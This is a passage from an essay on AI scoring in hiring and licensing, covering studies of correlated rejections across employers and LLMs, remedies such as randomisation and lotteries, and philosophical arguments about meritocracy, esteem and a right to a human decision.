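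Hedden and Raghavan's point about the number of jobs is convincing, but their point about time is less so, because someone who can't get a first job can't gain the experience that would raise their score. Their reply also depends on a fixed number of places, as they acknowledge, and a licensing exam has no such limit. If several licensing bodies adopted a model that undervalued one candidate's way of writing, they could all fail her without anyone else passing in her place. No study has measured this effect in licensing.

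### How often do models reject the same people?

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on real applicants. It analyses 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all assessed by one company, Pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from people chosen at random from its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't.

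The models turned down 42% of applications on average. If their decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have received no recommendations, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied for ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. If every employer had used the same model, both figures would have been about 42%, so using separate models seems to have prevented most of the possible overlap in rejections. Some overlap remained partly because Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against them at every employer they tried.

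Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people apply to only some jobs. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs that people with overlapping choices had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

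The same data show that pooling a vendor's results across many employers can make an audit miss adverse impact in individual positions. Overall, Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

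LLMs from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

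Kim and colleagues had 20 LLMs rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using an LLM picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been only 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently, and 75% if they had all used the same LLM. Some of the 20% were probably rejected with good reason, because they were poor matches for the job.

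In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of such agreement. They compared two versions of ten open-weight LLMs from ten developers: the base version, trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. Each model chose repeatedly between two invented candidates for a job. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

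The base versions excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained versions 17.3%. Ten models that each chose between two candidates at random would exclude about 1%, and ten that always agreed would exclude about 50%. Much of the increase probably reflects better judgment. How well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base versions' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained versions'. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. The post-trained versions excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. The models were small enough to run on a single chip and received short profiles instead of full CVs, so the rates may differ in real hiring.

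### Do human recruiters agree any less?

Bommasani and colleagues compared the Pymetrics results with the large American field experiment described earlier, which used invented candidates. In that experiment, the share of candidates who heard from no firm was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest the extra overlap at Pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of centralised algorithms.

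This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The field experiment used invented candidates designed to be about equally appealing, so recruiters had few weak candidates to agree on. Pymetrics assessed real people, some of whom may have suited few of the jobs, and the data contain no separate measure of their ability.

Human recruiters also share prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated people with foreign accents. If every accounting firm in a city prefers graduates of the same three universities, an able graduate of a fourth is judged almost as if the firms shared a score, even without software. But Bone and colleagues point out that racial discrimination varied widely between firms in the field experiment, so an applicant could hope to find a fairer employer. That would be harder if many firms used the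 same biased model.

A good shared score could help people whom recruiters overlook. In *How do AI-assisted human capital evaluations reshape opportunity?*, the management scholar Botelho describes the hope that standard criteria will remove individual evaluators' biases, but warns that if all evaluators converge on one idea of a strong candidate, "the non-obvious candidate will be skipped over". The same score could help graduates of lesser-known universities by ignoring where they studied and hurt returning parents by penalising career gaps, and it would do so wherever it is used. LLMs also appear to favour LLM-written text, which could count against people who write their own applications.

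Kim and colleagues also found benefits from sharing models in simulations that matched 60 applicants to 30 jobs. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because the firms competed for the same people. Applying widely also mattered less. When all firms used the same LLM, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. That helps people with little time to apply. In a smaller simulation that used the researchers' own ratings of the CVs, firms hired the best people when they used the most recent LLMs, even though those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones. Of the LLM options, the worst results came when all firms shared one LLM picked at random.

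### Possible remedies

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that buying from different vendors would achieve only part of what independent judgment would. Bone and colleagues recommend that firms customise their models by creating their own post-training data instead of relying on common public sets. Using different evidence might do more. A firm that sets a supervised accounting test learns things about an applicant that no model can get from the CV, and may find people its competitors' rankings missed.

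Institutions could instead combine several models into one score. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average of all the firms' estimates led to the best hires. Separate estimates were close behind, and an ordinary shared score was further behind. Employers would benefit from the average, but it is still a single ranking, so they would all rank the same people last.

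Creel and Hellman recommend randomisation, because models that are equally accurate overall can miss different people. Suppose ten applicants are qualified, and one model finds all of them except Juan while another finds all except Alice. An employer that always uses the first model never interviews Juan. If each employer picks one of the two models at random for each decision, both Juan and Alice have a chance, and accuracy stays the same.

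A firm with only one model could hold a lottery among applicants with similar scores. Ruth ranked 22nd at a firm that interviewed the top thirty. The firm could instead interview the top twenty and draw the other ten from those ranked 21st to 40th, giving each of those twenty applicants a 50% chance. If ten firms used the same ranking without a lottery, Ruth would get ten interviews and the applicant ranked 31st would get none. With a separate draw at each firm, both would get five on average, and each would have about a one in 1,000 chance of getting none. The lottery would also give the firms performance data on people with slightly lower scores.

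The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan object that applicants differ in merit, so their claims are not equal. The objection is good against a lottery among all 250 applicants, but weak when the score can't reliably distinguish the 22nd from the 31st. A lottery among closely ranked applicants would not help a good applicant whom the model wrongly ranks 200th. It would also be hard to defend for a licence, since some people would pass without having shown they were competent.

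A second chance suits exams better, provided the second assessor can reach a different judgment. In the earlier licence example, random errors would make Ruth fail twice in a row only about 3% of the time. If the program always marked her style three marks too low, that figure would rise to 25%. A second attempt marked by a person would help her more than one marked by the same program.

Employers usually can't tell whether they are all rejecting the same people, because each sees only its own applicants. A large vendor can, because it holds the same person's results from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain such data, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. Pymetrics provided its data voluntarily, but Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other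 vendors from doing the same.

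## Should an AI score settle a person's social standing?

An accounting firm can use an AI score to choose whom to interview without judging who deserves respect. In practice the two are hard to separate, because jobs and licences bring social standing, and a score used to allocate enough of them would largely determine standing too. Philosophers and sociologists were debating exams, degrees and rankings long before LLMs existed, and many of their arguments also apply to AI scores.

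### The case for a better judge

The case for AI assessors begins with how badly people judge one another. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht (2026), in *I Just Evaluated 200 Applications and I Have No Idea*, describes ranking 30 students for a federal award and cutting 200 job applications down to a shortlist. He has "little confidence in the quality" of his comparative judgments, which depend on where a candidate came in the pile and whether Inzlicht had a headache. He used no AI for this work and is no longer convinced that was the responsible choice.

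One evaluator's confession proves little by itself, but it fits the evidence that examiners often disagree about the same work. Suppose a firm's recruiters wrongly reject 30 of every 100 qualified applicants and a program would reject 20. If the firm keeps the recruiters because everyone is more comfortable with them, ten more of every 100 qualified applicants lose an interview. Those applicants could reasonably say the firm owed them the better method.

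Flint, Michigan, made a real choice of this kind in 2018, which the legal scholar Aziz Huq mentions in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower success rate.

Digging up a pipe shows whether the prediction was right. Employers rarely get such a clear answer about the people they hire, and there is hardly any evidence that a general-purpose LLM's ratings of CVs predict job performance. Replacing Inzlicht with an LLM might not remove the faults he describes, since an LLM's choice can also depend on which CV comes first.

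Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the general argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines would improve it, saying that decisions about people involve "special emotional and moral considerations". This is a strong objection to having a machine decide whether to excuse a poor exam result after a bereavement, but a weak one to having it check whether a set of accounts balances.

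If a program makes fewer mistakes than human judges, that justifies using it to fill jobs. It doesn't show that people with higher scores deserve more honour, which is the claim most critics of meritocracy dispute.

### Being good at a job and deserving honour

In an interview with Nils Gilman of the magazine *Noema*, the philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes choosing people for competence from meritocracy. Nobody sensible objects to choosing a surgeon or a pilot for competence, he says. Meritocracy adds the moral claim that if everyone has an equal chance, the winners deserve their winnings. Sandel (2021) points out in *The Tyranny of Merit* that, by the same logic, people who fall behind deserve their fate.

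Many people reply that society should make the competition fairer. Sandel thinks that even a perfectly fair competition would make winners arrogant and humiliate losers, because winners could no longer attribute any of their success to an unfair advantage. If he is right, a more accurate AI assessor could make the humiliation worse. Sandel also blames these attitudes for much of the populist anger of 2016. That claim is harder to establish, because stagnant wages and growing inequality over the same decades could also explain the anger.

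The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a 1960 book chapter, that success is poor evidence that a person is deserving. He uses "merit" more narrowly than usual, to mean how praiseworthy a person's conduct is, and contrasts it with the value of the result to others. Suppose Ruth studied for her licence at night after work, while another candidate had a private tutor, and both scored 80. They are equally useful to a client, but Ruth may have shown more merit in Hayek's sense.

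An AI assessor that reads only candidates' answers can't detect differences in how hard they worked or how much help they had. An institution could give it more data, such as each candidate's hours of work and the help they received. But Hayek argues that to judge merit, an assessor would need to know everything the person knew at the time, as well as their skill, energy and state of mind. It would also have to decide how they ought to have used their opportunities. He thinks a society that rewarded people on this basis would be the opposite of a free one, because everyone would have to live by other people's ideas of their duty.

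Hayek also predicts that a society in which everyone believed rewards matched merit would be "more unbearable to the unsuccessful" than one that admitted the connection was loose. He accepts that employers may promote people on a manager's view of their merit, as long as many organisations compete and none imposes "a single comprehensive scale of merit" on everyone. That condition would be harder to meet if most organisations relied on the same few AI models.

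### When the tests are fair

The sociologist Michael Young imagined a society with such a scale. The word "meritocracy" comes from his satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), whose narrator is a complacent sociologist writing in the 2030s. In Young's future Britain, as Civil and Himsworth, in *Meritocracy*, put it, the state judges everyone by the formula

I.Q. + effort = merit

The narrator recalls that a worker in the old, unfair Britain could tell himself he might have been a doctor if he had had the chance. Once everyone has had repeated chances at accurate tests, a person who keeps failing has "no ready buttress for his self-regard".

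In the story, better tests also end second chances. While the tests are still sometimes wrong, adults can ask to be retested at any age, because the country needs the talents of people who develop late. Then psychologists learn to predict adult ability from childhood. The age at which they can do so reliably falls from nine in 2000 to three in 2020. Retesting adults now seems pointless, and its defenders argue it at least keeps up the morale of people with low scores. The successful increasingly have successful children, and some politicians call for openly hereditary privilege. The narrator predicts that the resulting revolt will come to little, but is killed in it.

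The satire exposes a conflict in the case for better assessment, although it is not evidence of how people would behave. Ruth could retake her licence test because everyone accepted that one result might be wrong or that she might improve. A licensing body that trusted a program to predict her performance at forty would have less reason to let her try again.

*Down with meritocracy* (Young, 2001) calls it "good sense to appoint individual people to jobs on their merit". But Young objected that people with one kind of ability had hardened into a class that passed its advantages on to its children, and that schools had put a "seal of disapproval" on everyone else.

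The sociologist Randall Collins doubted that credentials reflected much useful ability. In *The Credential Society* (1979), he argued that people learn most job skills at work, and that American employers had raised their educational requirements faster than jobs had become harder. In his account, degrees serve largely to let the people who hold them keep others out of good positions, and when too many people get a degree, employers start asking for a higher one.

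AI assessors might open these occupations to people without the usual credentials. A woman without an accounting degree could prove to a program that she can prepare accounts, and an employer could afford to test thousands of people like her. If Collins's theory is right, this access might not last, because qualified accountants would probably help design the test and would gain from keeping their numbers small. Candidates could also spend heavily on coaching without any overall benefit. If all 250 applicants to Ruth's firm raised their scores by five points, the same thirty would get interviews.

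Collins's gatekeeping account seems too strong for some licences. Doctors with higher scores on the final American medical licensing exam were less likely to face disciplinary action later, so the exam probably measures something that matters to patients. The account is more convincing for a general degree requirement that no employer has ever checked against job performance.

### Measures that change what they measure

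A score can also change the people and institutions it describes. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, staff and students at American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. They found that schools had moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, because those scores counted in the ranking. Some put applicants with lower scores into part-time courses, where the magazine did not count students' scores at the time. Others gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which improved the schools' employment figures.

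Each ranking also influenced later ones. Surveys of schools' reputations made up 40% of the score, and respondents who knew little about a school could fall back on its previous rank. Suppose all respondents repeated a school's score from the previous year, and a clerical error lowered that score by ten points. The error would lower the school's score by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points a year later and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points the year after that, although nothing at the school had changed.

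Rankings may give applicants information and put pressure on complacent schools, as their defenders argue, but the schools also spent money and effort on their numbers that they could have spent on teaching.

Candidates have adapted to AI assessors in similar ways, for instance by presenting themselves as more analytical. In the memo cited earlier, Botelho predicts that "merit will be defined as whatever the tool rewards", and that people with the time and skill to work out what it rewards will win. Their polished applications would then become training data for the next model. Botelho is making an argument rather than reporting a finding, but the law schools show how this could happen. The deans had reason to respond to the ranking as long as they knew that applicants and employers read it, even if they didn't believe it measured a good education.

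*Seeing like a market* (Fourcade and Healy, 2017) describes how the data that organisations combine about a person from many sources works like a form of capital, because a good record gets that person better offers in many places. Fourcade and Healy call this "übercapital" or "eigencapital". Their later book, *The Ordinal Society*, describes eigencapital as "a vector of information that summarizes your situation and value" (quoted in Sauder, 2025).

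Credit scores are the clearest example. Lenders developed them to judge whether people would repay loans, but by the 2010s American employers and landlords were commonly using credit scores or reports too. A person with a bad record could miss out on a job, fall behind on payments as a result, and end up with a worse record.

Fourcade and Healy argue in *The Ordinal Society* that such rankings can seem legitimate even when they are based on bad data. People with good scores get convenient service and come to feel they have earned it, while people with bad scores get worse treatment and a suggestion that it is their own fault. This is a theory of how ranking works, and it does not establish how many people take a score as a verdict on their character.

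### Can a machine hold someone in esteem?

The philosopher Axel Honneth, in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), distinguishes three kinds of recognition that people need from one another. Love and friendship give them basic confidence. Equal rights give them self-respect, because others treat them as responsible adults. Esteem for their particular abilities and contributions gives them a sense of their own worth. Honneth builds on Hegel, who saw that recognition satisfies people only if it comes from someone whose judgment they respect in turn.

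On this view, an AI assessor's score is not esteem. When colleagues esteem Ruth as an auditor, they have some idea of what good auditing is and why it matters, and they treat her accordingly. A program can give her a score of 80 without caring about honest accounts or treating her differently. Even if future AI systems could hold real attitudes towards people, as some people may think, their esteem would give her social standing only if other people took notice of it.

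Chess shows how a calculated number can still carry a great deal of esteem. A formula updates players' ratings after every game, and the ratings predict results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect, from each game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76 points

where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Players admire a high rating, although nobody imagines that the formula admires anyone. They know that it records wins against other people, and a player who thinks her rating is too low can prove it by winning. An applicant who thinks that 71 out of 100 is too low for her CV has no such game to play.

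Esteem and contempt based on an AI score come from the people who adopt the score. A bank that refuses to hire anyone who scored below 80 has itself decided that a 79 disqualifies an applicant. Its managers are responsible for those rejections, because the program can't turn anyone away unless they give its score that effect.

### A right to a human decision

If people are responsible for using a score, candidates might have a right to a decision by a person. European law already restricts some fully automated decisions. Huq asks what could justify a general right to a human decision, mainly against the state. He considers whether humans decide more accurately overall, whether people need to take part and hear reasons, whether machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and whether they harm society more widely. He concludes that none of these grounds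 justifies such a general right.

Accuracy favours whichever method makes fewer mistakes, whether the judge is a person or an AI. Candidates' interest in taking part in the decision doesn't always favour human judges either. An examiner who marks an anonymous script hears nothing from the candidate, while a program could point out possible faults in her answers and let her respond before it gave a mark.

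Huq also finds the distinction between human and machine decisions less clear than it looks. He suggests that the question is usually when a person gets involved. He retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because of a mistake in an automated background check, which was discovered only when someone examined it. She benefited from having a person check the result, but that person did not need to make the original decision.

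Human review of an AI decision has to be genuine. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits and for a human referee to review and sign them. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. At that speed, a referee's signature might formally satisfy a right to a human decision while giving claimants little of what they wanted from that right.

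In place of that right, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if it matches how often things happen, so that of 100 applicants with a predicted 70% chance of success, about 70 would succeed. A worthwhile right would also have to cover how well the program tells candidates apart. If 20% of all applicants would succeed, a program that gave every one of them a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated in this sense but useless for choosing between them.

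The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reads Huq as supporting a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. This is persuasive for questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. But people disagree about what makes a decision about social standing "better", because no later outcome can show that a generous nurse deserved more esteem than a brilliant auditor.

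Shany (2023) considers the question using the reasons campaigners and lawmakers have given for new human rights in the past: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Surveys in which most people want a person to make the final hiring decision suggest that a right to a human decision might find political support, but the moral claim needs a separate argument.

### If AI scores became the main source of standing

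Suppose employers, universities, licensing bodies and landlords all came to rely on AI scores, and people learned to judge one another by them. Nobody has observed such a society, so what follows is a projection.

Someone would have to choose what the scores reward. In Young's satire, the test is how much a person adds to production. In reality, a developer might choose the training data and an employer might write the prompt, and neither would think they were deciding who is worthy. A model update could also change the standard without warning, as it did for the research papers described earlier, and people could lose standing without having done anything.

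An elected government could set the criteria instead. That would make someone answerable for them, but it would also create the official scale that Hayek feared. It would be safer for different bodies to set criteria for different purposes, as committees of doctors do for medical exams, and for no one to combine the results into a single score.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that goods such as money, office, education and honour each have their own proper grounds for distribution. He accepts that some people will have more than others within a sphere, but he warns against dominance, which occurs when success in one sphere also brings the goods of the others. By this standard, a good auditing score is a reason to let Ruth sign audits, but not to rent her a better flat or take her political opinions more seriously.

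A simple calculation shows how much separation can achieve. Suppose there are five spheres, each with its own ranking, and a person's place in one has no connection with their place in another. The share of people in the bottom half of all five is

(1/2)⁵ = 3%

so 97% of people are in the top half of something. If a single score ranks people in all five, half of them are in the bottom half every time. Real rankings overlap, partly because money helps people in most of them, so the true figure today lies somewhere between 3% and 50%. Scores that travelled from one sphere to another would push it up.

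People do use scores for purposes they weren't designed for when it is convenient. The first part of the American medical licensing exam is meant to show whether a candidate knows enough basic science. Hospitals began using the exact score to choose among applicants for specialist training, and since 2022 that part has been graded only as pass or fail. Many hospitals responded by giving more weight to the next part, which still has a numerical score. Withholding a score therefore helps, but employers who still have too many applicants will look for another one.

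Some people might escape the scores altogether, and if scores decided most people's standing, not needing one could become the highest status. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when a select few get human attention while everyone else gets an automated approximation. For example, a headhunter might take a future finance director to lunch, while Ruth's firm uses software to rank its junior applicants.

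Virtues that the scores left out would probably lose prestige, just as need-based scholarships lost money at law schools. Young's rebels object to this in their "Chelsea Manifesto". If people valued kindness, courage and sympathy as well as intelligence, they ask, who could call a scientist superior to a porter who is an admirable father? LLMs could be used to score kindness too, since they can read letters, messages and references. Leaving some virtues unmeasured would avoid two problems with this. People who knew their kindness was being scored would have a reason to perform it, and they would have to give the program access to parts of their lives that nobody now records.

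People with low scores would need some other basis for self-respect. At present, they can blame the assessor, which may be why people in the German experiment brooded less when an algorithm rejected them. Blaming the assessor would become harder as the scores became more accurate, or as more people believed in them.

Walzer and Honneth offer a more secure basis for self-respect. Walzer separates self-esteem, which depends on comparison with others, from self-respect, which people can have as equal members of a community. Honneth similarly ties self-respect to equal rights. A candidate who fails the auditing exam compares badly with those who passed, but she can still vote, sue, speak at a meeting and get a civil answer from an official. She would lose much more if a low score also made courts, landlords or neighbours take her less seriously.

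Institutions can also avoid ranking people more finely than necessary. Sandel calls merit "a threshold concept" and suggests that selective universities reject applicants who could not cope with the courses and then draw lots among the rest. He mainly wants to remind the winners how much of their success was luck, and is less concerned with giving unlucky candidates another chance. For a licence, a threshold without a lottery is enough. Ruth's clients need to know that she is competent to sign an audit, and publishing her exact mark would mostly give people another way to rank her.
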